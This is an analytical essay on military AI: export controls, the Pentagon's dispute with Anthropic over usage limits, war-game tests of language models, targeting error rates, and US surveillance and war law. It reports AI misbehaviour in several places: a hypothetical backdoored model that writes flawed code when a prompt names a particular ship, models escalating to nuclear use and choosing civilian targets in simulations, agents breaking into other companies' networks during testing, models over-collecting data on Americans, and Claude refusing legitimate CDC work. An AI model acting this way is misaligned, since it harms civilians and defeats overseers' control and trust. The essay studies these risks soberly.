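The chip shortage affects Chinese developers most when they train new models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Pentagon thinks smugglers have probably supplied chips to companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei for projects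 with potential military significance, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Export controls therefore slow China's development of new models more than they limit the PLA's use of existing ones.

### From models to fielded systems

Limits on how the Pentagon uses AI do not slow OpenAI or Google in building better models, except perhaps by reducing their revenue. These limits can only reduce the American lead in the systems that troops use, and a lead in models does not reliably indicate a lead in those systems.

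Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind American ones, and the Pentagon takes ten months to approve and install a new model while the PLA takes two. The PLA would then be using models two months ahead of the Pentagon's. If instead the Pentagon takes one month, as Hegseth's January strategy requires, and the PLA takes seven, the Pentagon would be a year ahead. A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The PLA does not publish how long it takes to adopt new models, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual gap.

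A model is also only one part of a military system. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the software needed years of work on data, networks and training before commanders relied on it. American forces have since used AI in war, but the PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

China has a different advantage, because its factories make drones and robots cheaply and in huge numbers. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The hardware was real, but spectators could not tell how well it would find targets while an enemy jammed its signals. If it works tolerably well, ten thousand cheap drones running year-old software might be more dangerous than a few hundred running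 the best available AI model.

Russia is the clearest example of a country that uses AI in war without leading in it. No Russian company has a model near the frontier, and sanctions have cut Russia off from most legal supplies of advanced chips. Yet its forces have used AI-guided drones in Ukraine and learned from the results. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses an Nvidia module in a Chinese-made computer to search for and select its own targets. A small program that recognises vehicles in video can do this, so Russia's lack of a frontier model hardly matters. Russia's drones are therefore a reason to take autonomous weapons seriously, but weak evidence that the Pentagon needs frontier models without usage limits to match them.

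### What holds the PLA back

The Communist Party wants an army that wins wars and never acts independently of the Party. In most PLA units, a commander and a political commissar share important decisions. A weapon that chooses its own targets fits badly into that system. The PLA's newspaper has written for years that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep to this position.

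PLA leaders also want AI because they distrust their officers' judgment. Probasco and colleagues think this makes software that advises commanders especially attractive. The purges probably make the distrust worse. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, says the Pentagon's 2025 report describes widespread removals of generals and admirals, some not previously public. An officer who fears for his career may prefer to follow the software's advice because he can blame it afterwards.

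In June 2026 the PLA's newspaper warned of AI that alters facts to suit its user's biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. If a general believes that Taiwan's defences will collapse in a week, such a model could confirm his belief even if the evidence contradicted it.

Lack of data also constrains the PLA. A model that supports targeting needs examples of how real enemies hide, move and jam signals, and exercises are a poor substitute. The PLA's networks have weak points too. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study of PLA contracts, suggests that the PLA may compensate by putting AI aboard weapons so they can keep operating when cut off from the network. If so, these weak points could lead the PLA to build more autonomous weapons.

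China's official position on human control is less restrictive than it sounds. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but to meet their definition a weapon had to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn beyond what people expected, among other criteria. A drone that circles over a valley and picks out tanks to attack is autonomous under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but not under the Chinese definition if an operator could recall it. Some Chinese officials have privately discussed arms control for AI, which suggests that they also see risks.

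China does face restraints, but Xi Jinping could relax most of the political ones without asking a court or a legislature, so American planners cannot count on them to last.

### The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

American estimates of a rival's weapons have been badly wrong before. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. US intelligence agencies had given the claim some support in February 1960, when they estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

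US analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country turned out rockets like sausages. Anyone who assumes that a system the PLA has requested already works, or that a parade proves how well weapons perform, risks making a similar mistake about China.

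By contrast, US intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviets might possibly have one by mid-1950, but considered mid-1953 the most probable date. They tested one on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the CIA's most probable date. On 20 September, before analysts had fully taken in the evidence of fallout, a CIA memorandum repeated the 1948 forecast. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had once expected the Soviets to need as long as twenty years.

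Soviet scientists built an atomic bomb quickly partly because spies gave them the design of the American plutonium bomb. Copying it saved them from testing many ideas that might have failed. Distillation gives Chinese developers a similar shortcut, and open weights then let the PLA use the resulting models within days. An analyst who judged China only by its chips would probably have expected its models to be more than six months behind American ones.

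Satellite photographs of launch sites quickly corrected the US belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union. Photographs can't show which model a Chinese command post runs or whether its officers trust it, so errors about China's military AI may last longer. This uncertainty hardly affects the case for limiting domestic surveillance, which has little to do with winning a naval battle. It matters more to the case for autonomous weapons, because the PLA might field drones that fight faster than people can direct opposing ones. The Pentagon would then have less time to make its own autonomous weapons reliable, but unreliable weapons would still be a poor response.

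## Whether usage limits weaken the military

Anthropic's two limits did little visible damage to military operations while the military was using Claude. The Pentagon probably lost more by excluding the company, because the National Security Agency badly wanted to keep Anthropic's newest model. The limits could still weaken the military in the future, since they stopped the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons around Claude. But public experiments suggest that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

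### What Claude Gov allowed

Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial product's. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. An operator could ask Claude Gov for help breaking into a foreign ministry's network, then have it sort the stolen files.

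Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to behave as people intend, running software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requiring users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had only a limited form of the monitoring software, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything or change the model's answer. Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts, and it had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy, which was a contract term. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, the company would probably never have known.

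Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also wrote that the model might "drift", getting worse as the company introduced new data. Anthropic's technical evidence, which the government did not rebut, indicates that both are unlikely. Once the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access the model, change it or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. To alter anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. If Anthropic had stopped supplying the Pentagon during a war, the installed Claude should have kept working and slowly become outdated.

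Michael soon changed his argument. In a court declaration on 17 March 2026, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" one. A company could do this by training a model to write sound code unless the prompt names a particular ship, and tests that never name the ship would miss the flaw. But any other supplier could do the same, and according to the court, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic itself, and the courts in California and Washington disagreed on that argument.

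### The refusals at the CDC

A model can also fail its users without sabotage, by refusing a legitimate request. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. This could happen because a scientist who asks how a virus spreads may use the same words as someone who wants to spread it. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work, and later told the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved". The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the remedy.

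The CDC was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, so the case is weak evidence about the military version. It is also weak evidence against the two contract limits, because deleting them would not have made Claude answer a question about viruses. The Pentagon still has reason to test for refusals in advance, since a fix that takes weeks would come too late for a unit in combat.

Neither limit is publicly known to have stopped a mission. Anthropic's head of public sector told the court that, apart from the dispute over terms, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The witness works for the company, but Hegseth had also praised Claude. The lack of known cases is incomplete evidence, because some blocked missions would be classified and planners rarely design a system around a use that the contract forbids.

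### The cost of excluding Anthropic

In April 2026 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the military was widening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security. By June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to put Mythos to use, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). It was unclear whether the NSA was using the model in live attacks.

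Also in June, Defense One (2026) reported, citing an official, that the NSA's red teams, which attack American systems to find their weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos. They had been authorised to use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for security researchers and selected organisations.

Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that stopping this work would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. As of August, the NSA still had permission to use Anthropic's products, and the Air Force had told its contractors they could, for now, ignore its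 order to remove the products.

The official's phrase overstates the danger, because the United States would still have had the NSA's own tools and other companies' models. That danger would also have come from losing a supplier, not from obeying the supplier's limits. Finding flaws in Pentagon software and attacking foreign networks are neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous killing. The Pentagon can fairly answer that Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits led to the break. Even so, the government chose to exclude the company entirely when it could have kept Claude for permitted work and bought another model for the rest.

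The harm to most other work was smaller, because the Pentagon needed only months to move most of its classified work to other suppliers. No public test compares how well troops did the same job with Claude and with its replacements, so it is unknown whether quality fell, or by how much. Switching quickly is also risky. The Pentagon fielded a version of Google's Gemini in four days, which is very little time to find out how a new model behaves in combat tasks, unless testing began before the commercial release.

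### Models in simulated wars

Researchers have tested language models in war games for several years. In 2024, one team found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and another found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US-China crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with newer models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

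On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and picked from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words without ranking them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack, and the opponent could not detect the change.

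| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself, so one game changes these figures by seven percentage points. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were simulated accidents that went beyond the already extreme steps it had chosen. Gemini started its one all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats usually failed, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

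GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its games against the other models. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The difference is still large enough to matter for military testing, because a team that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have reported that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious.

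Nuclear war games are indirect evidence about Anthropic's limits, because those limits did not forbid commanders from asking Claude for advice and nobody in the dispute proposed letting Claude launch nuclear missiles. The games were also artificial. One invented country had a risk-tolerant leader, which may have encouraged escalation, and the games were recognizable to the models as simulations in which no one would die.

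A test of targeting comes closer to the disputed use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put publicly available models into simulated conflicts and recorded how often they chose to strike civilian objects, which the law of war requires attackers to distinguish from military ones. It found that every model chose some civilian targets. Each also regularly chose dual-use targets, such as a power station that serves both a hospital and an air base. Attacking dual-use targets is lawful in some circumstances. The models differed enough that a good result for one would not justify trusting another. The Pentagon could improve on these results by training models for military work and giving them its targeting rules, but it would have to show that the training had worked.

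Models that carry out long tasks by themselves have also misbehaved outside war games. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine testing (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*).

Unreliability matters for surveillance as well. According to the court, Amodei warned in the negotiations that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an analyst who wanted files on a foreign agent's twelve contacts in Seattle might ask a model to trace them, and the model could go on to each contact's family, colleagues and neighbours and return files on several thousand people.

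Michael is less worried about such risks. In September he said that the Pentagon needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). But markets usually remove bad products only after customers have seen them fail.

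### A 2% error rate over 10,000 vehicles

Suppose a model looks for missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles in drone and satellite pictures, and correctly identifies 98% of the launchers and 98% of the other vehicles. If 100 of the vehicles are launchers, the model finds 98 of them, but it also marks 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles as launchers. Two thirds of the 296 vehicles on its target list are therefore not launchers.

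Human reviewers can remove most of the wrong entries if they have time. In this example, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each entry catches 95% of the mistakes, and one who spends thirty seconds catches 60%. Both rates are invented.

| Review of each entry | Total reviewing time | Wrong entries left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 198 |
| Thirty seconds | About 2.5 hours | About 79 |
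| Five minutes | About 25 hours | About 10 |

With three reviewers, the careful check takes just over eight hours, and many of the launchers may have moved by then. A commander who wants to strike within an hour has to add about 22 reviewers or accept a worse check. Review also won't find the two launchers the model missed, because nobody looks at vehicles it did not flag.

The mistakes may also follow a pattern. If the model mistakes a common kind of milk tanker for a launcher, it will probably do so wherever that tanker appears. An enemy who discovered this could park tankers beside a hospital to draw an American attack.

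### Human review in a hurry

People tend to rely more on a machine's advice when they are short of time. In a pathology experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants gave AI suggestions significantly more weight under time pressure, and wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy more. The AI also seems to have offset some of the harm from hurrying. A hurried reviewer with a good model may therefore do better than one working alone, but be less likely to notice the model's mistakes. The size of the effect could be quite different for targeting officers in war than for medical staff.

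Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, gives reasons to expect it among officers. Fast-moving battles encourage them to delegate decisions, and the average officer may not know enough about AI to judge its risks. Rejecting good advice from a machine can do as much harm as trusting the machine too much.

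In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had warned that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

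Human review prevented the boarding, but only at the last moment, after the report had spread through the military. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have helped, whichever chatbot the analyst used, because the work was ordinary foreign intelligence and people made every decision about the ship. This supports the Pentagon's view that its own procedures matter more than a supplier's terms, although those procedures nearly failed here.

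The bombing of an Iranian elementary school in the same war is harder to interpret. An American missile killed more than 150 people there, and critics quickly blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had relied on outdated intelligence that did not show the school. When that article appeared, it was still unclear whether a person had verified the target.

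AI may still have contributed by increasing the pace. Software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team checking every target as it came up would have had about 86 seconds for each. Fifty teams would have had more than an hour, and planners had presumably prepared many targets before the war. But good reviewers are scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

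### Human error and fast attacks

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes without AI. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. The network that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system labelled two returning jets "unknown". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew wrongly believed the network and the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft were working. An autonomous weapon would not have been tired or frightened, but it would have received the same bad data and might well have fired too.

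The reply is right that the model should be compared with people, not with perfection, but the comparison must also include how many decisions each makes. Analysts who examine 1,000 vehicles a day and misidentify 3% make 30 mistakes a day, while a model that examines 10,000 and misidentifies 2% makes 200. Using the model could therefore kill more civilians even though it is more accurate, unless commanders use some of the time it saves for checking or the faster attacks shorten the war.

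Hill and Gerras (2024) write in *Beyond Belief*, an article published by the US Army War College, that moral objections have rarely stopped armies from developing terrible weapons. They warn against confusing the claim that AI should not make lethal decisions with the claim that it cannot make them well. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about what AI can do well, so a sensible limit would end once a model met a stated standard, such as making fewer identification errors than trained crews who see the same pictures.

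Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Suppose a ship's radar detects ten missiles 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 83 seconds, and an officer who needs 15 seconds to approve each interception will have time to approve only five. The ship needs a defence that fires by itself once the crew has switched it on.

Navies have had such defences for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, using radar and fairly simple rules. A language model would add little to it and might respond too slowly. Michael's example of a hypersonic missile surrounded by decoys is harder, and AI could help, but a program trained on radar and infrared data would probably work better than a general-purpose model. In that case, limits on Claude would weaken the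 defence very little.

Anthropic's limit could hurt the military most in attacks with large numbers of drones. If an enemy jams the radio links, operators can no longer approve each target, and the drones must either turn back or select targets on their own. A small vision program on each drone can recognise a tank, so a frontier model might be more useful at the command post, where it could divide hundreds of targets among the drones before they lose contact. Whether the Pentagon should want this depends on how often the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier when the pictures are poor and the enemy is trying to deceive it, and war games with invented countries cannot measure that error rate.

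## Whether existing law limits surveillance and autonomous weapons enough

An "any lawful use" clause restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does. Surveillance law is strict when the government demands private records from a phone company but very loose when it buys similar records from a data broker. The law of armed conflict forbids careless attacks that endanger civilians, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Anthropic's two limits would have covered both gaps. OpenAI's amended contract covers most of the surveillance gap but little of the one on weapons.

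### The Fourth Amendment and phone records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so a court first has to decide whether the government has searched anything. Since the 1960s the main test has been whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and specify what they may search. The rules for intelligence work are less clear. In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for wiretaps in domestic security cases but did not decide whether the government needs them when it investigates foreign agents.

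Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it in 1976 to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 to the numbers a man had dialled. The government later used the 1979 ruling to defend its bulk collection of phone records.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to records of which phone towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. It held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they show so much about a person's life and phone users can't really avoid creating them. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search, and it said it was not considering collection techniques involving national security.

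The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled the question of shorter periods. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones within 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google logged users' positions about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The justices ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search, and the majority rejected any minimum period. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the third-party doctrine should apply because users had switched the service on. The ruling will probably not help the man convicted of the robbery, since courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

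For other kinds of data, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two questions from the opinion: how revealing the data are, and whether the customer shared them so that the company could see or use them. Emails and photos stored online should easily qualify for protection. Card payments are a harder case because the 1976 ruling on bank records still stands.

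### Purchased data

None of these cases involved the government buying data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what phone and internet companies can give the government without legal process, but it does not restrict data brokers, who get much of their location data from phone apps. Wyden (2024), an Oregon senator, wrote to the director of national intelligence that the government usually buys this data from a defence contractor, which buys it from a broker, which buys it from an app developer. He wrote that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had bought Americans' location data in this way, and that the NSA was buying records of their internet use. It took him nearly three years and a hold on the nomination of a new NSA director to get the NSA's purchases made public.

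The agencies believe they need no warrant to buy this data. According to *End-Running Warrants*, a legal analysis that predates *Chatrie*, such purchases break no statute, and no court has ruled on whether they are constitutional. The agencies' best argument is that a police officer can generally buy whatever is on sale to the public. In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) doubts that this holds for data the Constitution protects.

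*Chatrie* strengthens Tokson's side. If the government needs a warrant to demand a phone's location from Google, it would be odd if it could avoid the warrant by buying the data. Laperruque and Ringrose make this argument but expect no quick answer from the courts. Agencies buy data in secret, so few people can challenge a particular purchase, and the Supreme Court ruled on the warrant in *Chatrie* seven years after the police obtained it. One government argument, made by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, is that the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to buying location data tied to a phone's advertising number instead of its phone number. But a buyer can often work out whose phone it is.

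A data broker may be breaking the law when it sells people's data, even if the government can legally buy it. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against X-Mode, a broker whose data had reached the US military, because people had not given informed consent to the sale. Senator Ron Wyden had investigated the industry for seven years and knew of no company that warned people their data might go to national security contractors.

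The purchases have continued. In March 2026 FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate that the bureau buys commercial data and that it "has led to some valuable intelligence for us", according to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*. The FBI later noted that Patel had not mentioned location data.

Intelligence agencies have rules for buying commercially available data. Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* describes a framework from May 2024 with special safeguards for "sensitive" data. A later policy replaced it and requires agencies to assess, approve and report their purchases, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. These rules could stop a purchase, but the officials who must follow them can also change them.

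### Executive Order 12333 and Section 702

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, sets the general rules for American intelligence agencies. It governs collection that no statute covers, mostly abroad, and agencies can act under it without a court's approval. They may keep information about Americans if it fits certain categories, such as foreign intelligence or publicly available information. Under the Pentagon's procedures, anything the public can buy counts as publicly available.

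The order also bars agencies from collecting foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities, and requires them to use the least intrusive feasible technique inside the country. But a search for Chinese agents counts as counterintelligence, which the order permits. A president can amend the order alone, and may not have to announce the change. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that Justice Department lawyers had concluded that a president could depart from an executive order without issuing a new one.

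Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government require American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The stored messages include Americans' conversations with those targets, and the FBI can search them for an American's name without a warrant. The FBI reported that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, so tighter internal rules can greatly reduce them.

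Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. A special court approves the programme's rules for a year at a time and had last done so in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that the government can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Supporters hope to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter, expects "a very different 702" if they wait (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The matter was still unsettled in mid-November.

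The dispute over warrants does not address whether AI analysis of stored messages counts as a query. The statute defines a query as using search terms to retrieve communications. If a model read every stored message and summarized anything suspicious, without anybody typing an American's name, the government could argue that no query took place. A warrant requirement for queries might then not apply.

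### Profiles of one million people

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit wants to find Chinese agents in Southern California. It buys a year of location records, advertising data and social media posts for one million people, most of them American citizens. Ordinary software condenses each person's data into about 15,000 words, which somebody has to read and turn into a one-page profile.

An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour to read each file and perhaps another half hour to write the profile. A million profiles would take 1.5 million hours, or about 830 analysts working for a year, and would cost $75 million at $50 an hour.

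AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Each file would be about 20,000 tokens and each profile about 1,000. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and comparable models have since become cheaper. At the launch prices, reading all the files would cost $20,000 and writing the profiles $5,000. The total, $25,000, is one three-thousandth of the cost of the analysts. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost only $250,000.

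Buying the data could cost more than analyzing it. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought personal records of American service members for as little as 12 cents a person. At that price, records on a million people would cost $120,000. Detailed location histories would probably cost more.

| Step | Does the unit need a court order? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the data | No, in the agencies' view; courts have not ruled | Order 12333 and the agencies' own policy |
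| Match phones to names | No clear requirement | The same |
| Have a model write the profiles | No clear requirement | The same, plus the Privacy Act |
| Ask the FBI to search Section 702 messages for people the model flags | No | The FBI's internal approval rules |
| Wiretap one of those people | Yes | FISA, or a criminal wiretap order |

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to regulating the profiles themselves. It forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute authorises the record, the person agrees to it, or it is pertinent to authorised law enforcement. A profile noting that someone attends a mosque or went to a protest could break the Act, though the government would probably argue that the law enforcement exception covers catching spies.

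The unit would therefore clearly need a judge's approval only after the model had examined all one million people. A court might extend *Chatrie* to the purchase and make the whole project unlawful. Until then, government lawyers could approve the project in good faith under a contract that allows "any lawful use".

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has three main rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A 1977 treaty sets out these rules in detail. The United States has not ratified it but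 accepts the core of all three rules as binding.

These rules would forbid some uses of an unreliable model. In the earlier example, two thirds of the vehicles on the model's list of missile launchers were not launchers. A commander who knew this and struck every vehicle on the list without checking would break the law, even if no contract term forbade the attack. However, the commander would have to know how often the model was wrong.

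The law is much less clear about a drone that circles over a valley and attacks any tank it recognises. No treaty sets a maximum error rate or says that a person must approve each strike. The Pentagon's law of war manual treats the rules as duties of people, not weapons, so the officer who launches the drone has to judge in advance whether its attacks will be lawful. The valley may be empty of civilians at dawn and have a school bus on its only road at eight. The officer can limit the drone to certain hours and a certain area, but the drone cannot weigh the value of a tank against the lives of the children on the bus. Other countries and many lawyers argue that proportionality therefore requires a person to decide close to the time of the attack, but the United States does not accept that as a general rule.

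Enforcement is also weak. The military can court-martial soldiers who commit war crimes, and serious violations of the laws of war are federal crimes, but American courts have generally refused to review targeting decisions.

Directive 3000.09 adds testing and senior review to these rules, but the deputy secretary can waive the review. In the first week of a war over Taiwan, for example, he could waive it to send a new drone swarm into combat. If the swarm's attacks obeyed the law of war, its use would be lawful, and an "any lawful use" clause would allow it.

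Rosen also points to the opposite problem, that updating such a directive usually takes too long to keep pace with the technology. She argues that neither law nor policy has dealt properly with civilian harm from software that only proposes targets.

### OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's limits

OpenAI and the Pentagon described the same deal differently, and the wording supports both descriptions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes clauses that let the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes" and then add restrictions. OpenAI has not published the full contract.

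The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, though it sounds like Anthropic's limit. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than human control, so the clause may forbid very little. OpenAI's third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, has the same weakness because it covers only decisions that already require a person's approval.

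OpenAI says the Pentagon can't avoid these clauses by changing its policies, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time.

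The surveillance clause of 28 February was also weak. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with existing laws and orders. The Southern California project might have complied with it, because the unit had a foreign intelligence purpose and the data were for sale. After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March. The new clauses bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the model for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". They specify that this prohibits deliberate tracking, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

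On a plain reading, this would forbid the Southern California project, and it goes further than the law. It is also stricter in one respect than Anthropic's limit, which covered only mass surveillance, because it protects even a single American whom the Pentagon wants to track. The word "intentionally" could weaken it by leaving room for Americans' data that the Pentagon picks up while investigating foreigners. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the government might read it as banning only what the law already bans. But then the words about purchased data would have almost no effect, and courts usually try to give effect to every part of a contract.

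OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That would keep the model away from most Section 702 data, but the promise is not among the clauses OpenAI quoted. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

| Use | Existing law | OpenAI's contract after 2 March | Anthropic's two limits |
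|---|---|---|---|
| Profile a million Americans from purchased data | Probably allowed for a foreign intelligence purpose | Forbidden if deliberate | Forbidden |
| Track one American with purchased data | Often allowed | Forbidden if deliberate | Allowed |
| Profile a million foreigners abroad | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
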